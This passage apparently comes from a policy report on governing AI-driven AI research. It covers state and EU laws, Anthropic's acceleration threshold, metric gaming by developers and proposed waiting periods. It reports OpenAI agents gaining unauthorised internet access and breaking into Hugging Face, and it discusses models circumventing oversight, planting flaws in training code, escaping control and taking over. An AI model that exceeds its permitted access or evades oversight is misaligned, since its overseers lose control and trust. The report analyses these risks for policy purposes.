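Even when the data of several companies is combined, a company can use its own figures to learn about the others. If the annual report gives an average automation share of 25% for four developers, one whose own share is 10% can work out that the other three average 30%, and may decide to speed up. Charnock and colleagues worry that competitors would react this way if a company published a large shift of computing power to internal use. The government could publish broad ranges instead of averages, which would make the calculation much less precise. ARI's security controls would lower the risk of theft from the confidential filings but couldn't remove it.

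#### Gaming

A company could make its research look less autonomous by having someone click "approve" on every result. ARI's oversight test should catch this, since a person who approves hundreds of results an hour can't be assessing them. The company could also lower the reported share of autonomous work by counting the chips that serve customers in the total. If autonomous work takes 20% of its research computing, and research takes half of all its computing, the company could then report 10%. It could raise its review rate by checking the easiest outputs. Detailed measurement rules would stop some of this, and examiners with access to the records could find more.

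Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, because published safety frameworks leave a written record that regulators can later use against them. This seems too optimistic about companies under pressure from investors and competitors. They also acknowledge that outsiders can hardly check a report without access to the internal models and the systems around them.

#### Expertise

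Much of this information would probably go to CAISI, which the executive branch created. In June 2026 Congress had still not formally authorized it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft bill would authorize $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. Later that month the House Science Committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). IFP considers $84 million a year and 184 staff the minimum, and wants CAISI to place some of those staff inside the companies. ARI proposes permanent oversight teams like those the Federal Reserve assigns to the largest banks.

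Officials could use the filings without settling whether an intelligence explosion is coming. If one developer's review rate halves in a quarter while the others' stay the same, an official can ask why and send an examiner. Working out what caused a speed-up would take much more expertise, and METR's team was still unsure of the cause after eleven weeks inside Anthropic. Authorization also doesn't provide money, which Congress has to appropriate separately. If a reporting law took effect before CAISI had hired enough analysts, the first filings might go unread.

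## What existing laws and codes say about internal use of models

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to send some reports on their internal use of models to a government office. New York will do the same from 1 January 2027, and Illinois is phasing in a similar law. The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice also cover some of what a developer does with a model before release. None of these requires developers to report how much of their research is done by AI.

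In April 2025 the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an early study of how companies use advanced models internally and who oversees that use. It found that some governance frameworks could "in theory" be interpreted to cover internal deployment, which other experts had called a potential legal loophole. Three US states have since passed laws that explicitly mention internal use, which closed that loophole for the largest developers in those states. Apollo Research also complained that outsiders knew very little about internal systems. This has changed much less, because officials receive the new reports in confidence. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), published the month California's law took effect, still described regulation as requiring minimal disclosure of internal use, with most duties starting at release.

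### What California requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its duties on internal use apply to "large" developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The framework must cover risk from internal use, including "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". It must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The law doesn't define "extensively". A model that runs thousands of research agents would surely qualify, but the OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging Face might not, because only a few employees used it.

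The company decides what to promise in its framework, and the state can fine it for breaking those promises, which discourages specific ones. A developer that promises to measure its research automation every month can be fined for missing a month, while one that promises to "monitor relevant trends" runs little risk of a fine. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large.

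Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" they have made of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer notifies the office in writing of another "reasonable schedule". The word "any" weakens the requirement, because a company that assessed nothing in a given quarter would seem to have nothing to summarise. How often the office receives information therefore depends on how often the company's own framework requires an assessment. Charnock and colleagues point out that the law also doesn't specify what information about internal deployment a developer should disclose.

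The law requires the office to review the incident reports that developers submit, and allows it to forward them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. It does not expressly require anyone at the office to read the internal-use summaries, or expressly allow the office to forward them. The office's annual public report, which starts in 2027, will cover only incidents. An official who learned from a summary that a company's research was running with very little oversight would have no express power to tell CAISI.

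SB 53 requires a public report on a model only when the developer deploys it, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. Internal use therefore doesn't trigger the report, however long it lasts. Giving an outside evaluator access to an unreleased model doesn't count as deployment either.

Two other rules in SB 53 are relevant to the redactions and understatements at Anthropic. A company that redacts a document it publishes under the law must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 didn't require Anthropic to publish METR's November assessment, so this rule didn't apply to the redactions in it. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. The ban probably wouldn't cover a false claim about research speed unless the speed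 affected such a risk.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who sees that nobody checks the AI's experiments any more may not be one of them. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation.

### Whether faster research counts as a catastrophic risk

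Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must meet several tests at once. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. All of the harm must come from a single incident. In that incident, a frontier model must be doing at least one of the following:

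- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Research acceleration alone does not meet this definition. If a company began improving its models twice as fast, that would not in itself involve an incident or injury. If the news reduced its competitors' market value by $100 billion, that loss would not count either, because the law excludes losses in the value of equity.

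Acceleration could still matter as a cause. Suppose a developer uses model A to build model B faster than its staff can test B, and there is a foreseeable risk that B will escape control and disable a hospital network. The definition covers the use of "a frontier model" that contributes to an incident involving "a frontier model", and the wording doesn't require them to be the same model. On this reading, a developer assessing its internal use of A has to consider what B might do. The developer could reply that the danger comes from B and belongs in B's assessment. It could also argue that the risk isn't foreseeable, since nothing like it has happened.

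The requirement to consider whether a model could circumvent oversight bears more directly on automated research. A model that writes much of a company's training code has many chances to insert a flaw that reviewers miss. To assess that risk, the company needs to know how much of the code people check and how carefully. ARI's proposal would require developers to report a similar figure. SB 53 lets them withhold it and send the state a summary saying that the risk is low.

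The law's annual review is unlikely to change this. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but its remit doesn't include the definition of "catastrophic risk". Making research acceleration a separate legal category, as some people propose, would take new legislation.

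Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, but the definition of one is also narrow. Most of it doesn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, which caused no known deaths or injuries, and there is no sign that the damage came anywhere near $1 billion. The remaining category covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, but it excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit that deception. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, so the exclusion might not apply, but it's debatable whether the models deceived OpenAI or just exploited a flaw in its security. A company in OpenAI's position could therefore argue in good faith that it had nothing to report.

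### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's RAISE Act now closely follows California's SB 53, including its definition of catastrophic risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned the two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Most of the remaining differences give New York's regulator more power.

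The amendments, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, let a developer send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months only if an office in the Department of Financial Services agrees. The office may share the summaries with other government bodies. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each. Large developers will also pay the office's running costs, so it should have less trouble than CAISI paying for analysts.

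New York will bar large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, even before the model is released. The statement mostly contains basic facts such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, but it must also include "all the information required by the office". That phrase, together with the department's broad rulemaking authority, might allow officials to ask about automated research. A developer would probably respond that the phrase covers only identifying details like owners and addresses.

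The act may not cover every internal model, because it applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York State. A released model meets that condition as soon as someone in New York uses it. An unreleased model might not, for example if it runs in a Texas data centre for staff in San Francisco. If even one researcher in a Manhattan office uses it to run experiments, the act probably applies. Unlike SB 53, the act has no section on whistleblowers.

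Illinois was the third state to pass a comprehensive law on frontier AI and the first to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The duty to have a framework and the annual audits begin a year later. The clause on internal-use summaries has no start date of its own, so developers appear to owe these summaries from 2027. Like New York, Illinois sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and requires a similar disclosure statement.

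The auditor will check whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework and with the duty to send internal-use summaries. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings.

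This would correct a weakness in California's approach. If a company promised quarterly assessments of internal use and skipped two, an auditor should notice. But like an audit under the White House accord, this one tests compliance, and a company can fully comply with a framework that contains no measure of research automation.

All of these state duties could also change if Congress passes one of the pending federal bills. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

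### The EU AI Act before and after release

Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, most duties for general-purpose models apply only once a developer has placed the model on the EU market. That happens when the developer first supplies it there for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before that point. It separately excludes models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.

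Going by the articles alone, a developer that never supplies a model to anyone else has no duties under the Act for using it in research. Recital 97 makes this less clear, though recitals only guide courts in interpreting a law's articles and can't create duties by themselves. The recital says the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and don't affect people's rights. This implies that some internal uses could bring a model under the Act. It also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

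AI research could count as essential for providing a product, because the successor model is a product and a company that relies on AI for most of its research might be unable to build it in time without the internal model. The counterargument is that this product doesn't exist yet and Article 2 expressly excludes development from the Act. The counterargument seems stronger, because an article outranks a recital. But it would be odd for the Act to exempt the most dangerous models because their developers keep them private, and the recital's sentence on systemic risk suggests that legislators didn't want this. That sentence matters for practically every frontier model, because the Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state thresholds.

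The law is clearer once a developer releases the model in the EU. The provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and mitigate risks from its development as well as its use. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with California's $1 million.

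### Automated research in the EU code of practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. An appendix to the chapter lists the capability to automate AI research and development as a possible source of systemic risk, along with capabilities such as long-term planning and evading human oversight. The chapter also requires every signatory to assess the risk of losing control of a model, and its description of that risk includes models that autonomously create or improve other AI systems.

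The code addresses automated research more directly than any of the state laws. A signatory must consider whether its model's research abilities add to systemic risk, evaluate the model, and compare the result with risk levels it defined in advance. It should develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. But the code sets no limit on how fast research may go, and it treats automation as a possible source of harm rather than a harm in itself. A signatory that automated half its research could conclude that people remained firmly in control and continue.

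Signatories also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model when they release it. As Charnock and colleagues note, Measure 7.1 of the code requires the report to describe how the developer has used the model, including "its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". None of the state laws requires developers to disclose anything this closely related to automated research. But the code doesn't specify how much detail to give, so "we used the model to write and debug training code" might be enough. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the EU reports go to officials, whereas California makes developers publish their release reports.

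### Six months with an unreleased model

Suppose a developer with offices in San Francisco, New York and Chicago starts using an unreleased model, A, on 1 March 2027. For six months, A writes training code, runs experiments and generates data for a successor, B. The developer releases B worldwide on 1 September and never releases A. Each model was trained using more than 10^26 operations. The developer has more than $500 million in revenue and has signed the EU code.

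| When | Duty | Where | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1 March | Keep a disclosure statement on file | New York, Illinois | Whether New York can ask about research use |
| Before 1 March | Review A's risks and safeguards as the company's framework provides | California, New York | Whether the planned use is "extensive" |
| Every three months | Send a confidential summary of any assessment of risk from internal use | California, New York, Illinois | What it must contain; whether a longer interval applies |
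| If a critical safety incident occurs | Report it within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | All three states | Whether the event meets the narrow definition |
| March to August | Assess and mitigate systemic risk from A | EU | Whether the Act applies to A at all |
| By 1 September | Publish a report on B | All three states | Little, but the report need not mention A |
| By 1 September | Send the AI Office a report on B | EU | Whether any part of it must describe A's work |

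The last row is uncertain because Measure 7.1 concerns the use of the model that the report is about, which here is B. The developer would have to disclose any work B had already done on a third model, but the measure doesn't clearly require disclosure of A's work on B. A might still appear elsewhere in B's documentation, for example as a source of training data.

None of these duties depends on how much of the research A does. If A's share rose from 15% to 30% in May, the developer would not have to file anything new. The increase would appear in that quarter's summary only if the developer thought it relevant to catastrophic risk and chose to include it.

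The result also depends on how much computation the developer used to train A. If it used 5 × 10^25 operations, A would not be a frontier model under any of the state laws, and only the state duties in the table that concern B would still apply. A could still be very good at research, since developers can train a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. A would still be above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but it would remain unclear whether the Act covers unreleased models.

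If the developer released A in October after all, it would have to publish reports on A in the three states and send one to the AI Office. The AI Office report would have to describe A's use in developing B, but B would already have been on the market for a month.

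## Anthropic's acceleration threshold and other company triggers

No law in force imposes a duty that depends on the speed of AI research, but Anthropic's safety policy calls for extra precautions once AI progress runs at twice its earlier pace and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article with a bot as co-author, quotes a stock market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic told investors that it had reached this threshold.

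### How Anthropic defines the threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic can cross the threshold for automated AI research in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Or there could be a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has four conditions:

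- Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
- The new rate is also double the fastest rate Anthropic has observed without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automation is plausibly a substantial cause, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

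Doubling the rate means making two normal years of progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold effective gain. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Anthropic has reworded this definition twice since February 2026. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one, which some readers took to mean that researchers would become twice as productive. According to Anthropic's policy update log (2026), version 3.1, from April, clarified that only the models' capabilities count.

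The July revision dealt with a harder case, in which a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress but AI help brings it back to normal. AI is then doubling the pace from what it would otherwise be, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because progress is no faster than before and may continue at the same rate. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and it admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

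The threshold is a reasonable way to look for a runaway loop. But Anthropic could hand over most of its research to AI, and lose much of its oversight, without crossing it, as long as progress didn't speed up enough and the models couldn't yet replace the whole research staff.

### What version 3 changed

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy could have forced it to stop training if it crossed a threshold. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes that policy as a binary trigger, under which the company would stop unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. For research automation, the policy also required a written case identifying the most immediate risks from misaligned models and explaining how Anthropic had mitigated them.

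On 10 February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old threshold, but warned that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it introduced version 3 and dropped the pledge to pause. It cited competition, arguing that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. This argument has some force regardless of what Opus 4.6 could do. Still, Anthropic gave up its strictest response just as it was becoming unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold.

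Under version 3, Anthropic plans to do the following at the threshold:

- complete ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers;
- keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems;
- test Claude's alignment systematically, including by examining the model's internal workings;
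- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes combined;
- publish risk reports on all of this, with at least one outside reviewer.

Some of this work was under way or finished before November. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 6 October, nearly three months early, the company met its goal for finding ways around its safeguards. That goal was narrower than the plan in the policy because it covered only safeguards against chemical and biological weapons.

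The policy also contains much stricter standards, which Anthropic recommends for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following alone. For example, a developer should be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a model over the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it can make that argument or loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument, but its own protections fall short of theirs.

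Neither promise is likely to have much effect soon. OpenAI is openly trying to automate AI research, and Anthropic would struggle to get clear evidence about models that its competitors keep private. Anthropic can still pause in other circumstances and says it would strongly consider doing so, but that is a much weaker promise than its old one.

The firmest consequence of crossing the threshold is outside review. If a risk report covers a model over the threshold and the public version omits important information, Anthropic must give an almost complete version to at least one reviewer with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether the redactions are justified.

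### From a "very low" risk to a possible crossing

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. In its May review of that argument, METR criticized Anthropic's staff survey for its small sample, leading framing, a miscounted answer, and questions too coarse to yield calibrated answers. METR also found that Anthropic had not considered that AI could greatly speed up research well before fully automating it, and that this could be dangerous too.

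METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion with only the report to go on. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR's objection about partial automation looks well judged in hindsight, because the acceleration it found at Anthropic in October came mostly from AI assisting people.

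In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that it had not met the reworded threshold but was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

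Anthropic's system cards then gave a series of estimates. The figures and statements below come from accounts by thezvi and Zinner.

| Document (2026) | Pace compared with the earlier rate | Has Anthropic crossed the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| August risk report | Less than 2 times | No, with less confidence than before |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 times | No doubling established |
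| Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 times | No doubling established |
| METR's assessment, 5 November | About 1.9 times on Anthropic's index | Left open |
| Mythos 5.2 system card, 9 November | No figure | Not with this model, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| Stock market filing, 10 November | No figure | Yes, judging by expected future models |

The figures that seem to climb steadily towards two from September onwards measure different things, and the choice of models and indicators accounts for a good part of the variation. METR's 1.9 includes unreleased models, and without them its estimate was also about 1.7. One indicator in the private version of the August report had already implied 1.97.

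### The dispute in November

The day after METR published its assessment, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, and had neither worked on the assessment nor seen the redacted evidence. METR had found that progress was about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted, and Cotra reasoned that this roughly matched what the policy describes.

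On a strict reading, the policy requires more than METR found. Its second condition requires a comparison with the fastest extended period without much AI help, while METR compared the past year with the average pace between March 2024 and October 2025. The fourth condition requires further acceleration to seem likely, but METR concluded only that there was a "significant risk" of it, in a passage thezvi reproduces. However, Anthropic doesn't need to have observed a doubling if it expects one.

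In the original version of its stock market filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the 10 November version, as Zinner quotes it, the company had "made a determination that we have met this threshold" based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones.

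This can be consistent with the system card published a day earlier, because the card covers a single model. But the distinction could matter for outside review, which the policy requires when Anthropic concludes that a model covered by a risk report crosses the threshold. If Anthropic has crossed it only through models it expects to build, it could argue that the requirement doesn't apply yet. That would be a poor outcome, because outsiders have even less information when the decision depends on forecasts. The filing does not identify the future models or state how much acceleration Anthropic expects and when. Anthropic also redacted evidence from METR's assessment, including forecasts for future models.

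According to ETV Bharat, the analysis that Sam McCandlish had promised on 5 November was also to cover where Anthropic stood against the policy and what new safety measures it was taking. By 12 November, Zinner had found no announcement of Anthropic's determination that it had crossed the threshold, either in its newsroom or on its policy page. In the filing, Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" and that further reports would follow.

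### Why a rate is hard to use as a trigger

Checking a threshold based on how much AI has sped up progress requires a history of many models and an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI, whereas a test of one model's abilities can produce a result in days.

#### Baseline

If the fastest three generations before AI began to help much had improved 20% faster than METR's comparison period, METR's estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's policy refers to the company's own pace or the whole industry's, which matters because the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. The other baseline, the rate Anthropic would expect without AI, gets harder to estimate every year because nobody does frontier research without AI any more.

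#### Time lag

Acceleration shows up late in model scores, because a new model's scores reflect research that people and AI did months earlier, and a trend needs several models. Suppose progress runs at 1.4 times the old rate for six months and then at 2.4 times for the next six. The year's average is 1.9, so a company using that average would think it was still below the threshold half a year after passing it. Letting the company count expected acceleration reduces this delay, but it replaces a measurement that outsiders can partly check with a forecast that they can't.

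#### Attribution

One could also measure how much faster researchers work and calculate the effect on progress. Cotra did this calculation in reverse, asking how much faster they would have to work to double the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, a year at double the usual pace brings an 81-fold gain. If computing power still contributes only its usual factor of 3, algorithms must contribute 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3). If research depends equally on labour and computing power for experiments, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes nine times as much labour.

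Cotra's own range is four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. This makes the 12-fold gain in Anthropic's staff polls look less absurd. On the same assumptions, 12 times as much labour would make overall progress only about 2.2 times as fast, because computing power for training would keep growing at its old rate.

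The agreement is not strong evidence, because the result depends heavily on the assumed importance of labour. If labour's exponent were 0.7 instead of 0.5, about five times as much labour would be enough. A company could therefore know exactly how much faster its staff worked and still not know whether it had crossed the threshold.

#### Noise

The 95% confidence interval around METR's 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the data are consistent with values well below two and clearly above it. One more model could move the central estimate above two. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify how sure the company must be of a doubling before it acts. METR's estimate would be enough if the policy required a one-in-four chance, but would fall well short if it required 95% certainty. The lower standard makes more sense for a precaution, because acting early mostly means extra monitoring and security work that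 Anthropic intends to do anyway.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's levels

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it makes a generational improvement (such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3) possible in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, sustained over several months.

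The Critical level therefore requires progress at five times its 2024 rate, so a doubling like the one METR found at Anthropic would fall far short. But the consequence of reaching it is much stronger than Anthropic's, because OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. The High level doesn't require OpenAI to measure overall progress, though the company would still have to judge how much a good mid-career engineer would help each of its researchers.

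The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework separates acceleration from automation, much as Anthropic does. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, and the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI at roughly comparable cost. That version also extended Google DeepMind's safety reviews to large internal deployments of models at these levels. The framework gives no number for "substantially", so nobody could use a figure like 1.9 to show whether Google DeepMind had crossed its acceleration level.

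## A waiting period before new models may do AI research

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei proposed a waiting period before new models may do AI research. It is one of his five principles for AI legislation, along with risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, and capability checkpoints that would hold back a model if its safety had not kept up. Because the waiting period depends mainly on the calendar, it doesn't require estimating how fast research would have gone without AI, as Anthropic had to do to decide whether it had crossed its acceleration threshold.

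### The legal wait and Anthropic's own steps

Amodei describes the use of AI to improve AI as a spectrum. At one end are routine jobs that models have done for years, such as writing code to filter training data. At the other end, each model would build its successor without human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that any company would be reckless to let it.

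Amodei proposes a waiting period in a passage that Lifland (2026) quotes in full in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. After training a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities", a company could not use it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could later lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei's legislation would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

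Anthropic has adopted a waiting period "as an experiment". For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable, though staff can still use it for safety and security work. Amodei said Anthropic may lengthen the period over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

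Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted to improve security and alignment first. It has moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security, and more than 100 others will follow. It has also fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

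Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. A company can keep improving its methods while it waits to start a training run, then use the better methods in that run. Moving more than 100 people out of capability work may slow Anthropic more than the later start date does.

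Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* also points out that Anthropic had disclosed a pretraining delay of "more than a month" in its stock market filing of 26 October, earlier than the headlines suggested. Nobody outside the company had seen the original November date, so they can't check how much of the delay is real. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

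### What stops and what continues

Suppose a company uses model A for its research and has just finished training model B. Without a waiting period, it would immediately use B to help develop model C by writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. If B is better at this than A, C arrives sooner and can start work on D sooner. A waiting period delays the use of B for research. During that time, staff continue to develop C with A's help, and they can keep using all their chips.

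Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows a nuclear reaction. A fixed wait has little effect when models improve slowly and more effect in a runaway loop, when they improve quickly. If better models double the pace of research every year, a company using a model that is 60 days older works at about 89% of the speed it otherwise could. If they double the pace every three months, it works at about 63%. This gives a fixed wait a real advantage over a rule that officials would have to tighten as research accelerated.

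The waiting period is meant to give people time to study the new model before it helps to build another. They could test it for hidden misbehaviour and check that their monitoring still works on it. But Anthropic's rule, as worded, only bans one use of the model and doesn't require anyone to test it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter rule that would allow no internal use except safety testing until the wait was over.

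Fourteen days may be too short for this work. annawang expects more capable models to have problems that are hard to find in a brief test, such as problems in how they behave in large groups or over long tasks. OpenAI's leaders took weeks to understand what their agents' unauthorized internet access meant.

### How much time a wait would buy

In September, Amodei argued that even "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested his waiting period in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI progress could accelerate. In that model, a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delays are short because research continues with the best AI model already in use,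 which is only slightly behind the one on hold.

The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a much simpler estimate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that six more generations of Claude will appear before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control. If all progress stops for 14 days for each generation, the company gains 6 × 14 = 84 days. He considers this generous, because he thinks there may be far fewer than six generations left and research would not really stop.

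Six 60-day waits add up to 360 days, close to the lower end of what Amodei had hoped for. Gould and Bostock's figure is about a third of that, mainly because simply adding up the waits assumes that research stops completely during each one. Suppose instead that each new model makes research twice as fast as the one before. During a 14-day wait, the company can use the old model to do what would have taken 7 days with the new one, so it loses 7 days. Over six generations it loses 42 days, close to Gould and Bostock's figure of 37.

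For a 60-day wait, this method gives 180 days, still well above 126. The gap probably remains because AI can improve in many small steps instead of six large ones. A longer wait slows those improvements, so the model on hold has a smaller lead over the one in use. This would also explain why a wait more than four times as long produces a delay only 3.4 times as long.

| Estimate | Delay to what | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
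|---|---|---|---|
| Häggström's count | Loss of control after six generations | At most 84 days | At most 360 days (60-day wait) |
| Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60-day wait) |
| Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60- to 90-day wait) |
| Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60- to 90-day wait) |

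Lifland's figures are medians from wide distributions. They suggest that about half of the delay would come after AI had taken over AI research entirely, when people would probably need the time most. His estimate agrees with Gould and Bostock's, but this adds little confidence because both rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling. Lifland also assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, and he acknowledges that this is generous.

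The underlying forecast is sensitive to its assumptions. According to *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), the AI Futures model assumes that computing power grows by about 180% a year and that AI quickly gets better at choosing and judging experiments. ronbodkin built a variant in which AI is much slower to learn whether a measured gain has real value. This change moves the date when AI can outdo top experts from June 2027 to February 2029, a shift of 20 months, which is far more than any of the waits would cause. The estimates are better evidence that a wait would cause a delay of months than that the delay would be exactly 126 days.

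### How a company could evade the rule

#### When training ends

It is often unclear which day counts as the end of a frontier model's training. Suppose a company finishes pretraining on 1 March and reinforcement learning on 15 April. If it counts from 1 March, a 14-day wait ends a month before the model is complete and causes almost no delay. If it counts from 15 April, the wait delays use of the finished model, but under a literal reading of Anthropic's rule, researchers could use the unfinished model in early April because the 14 days would not have started.

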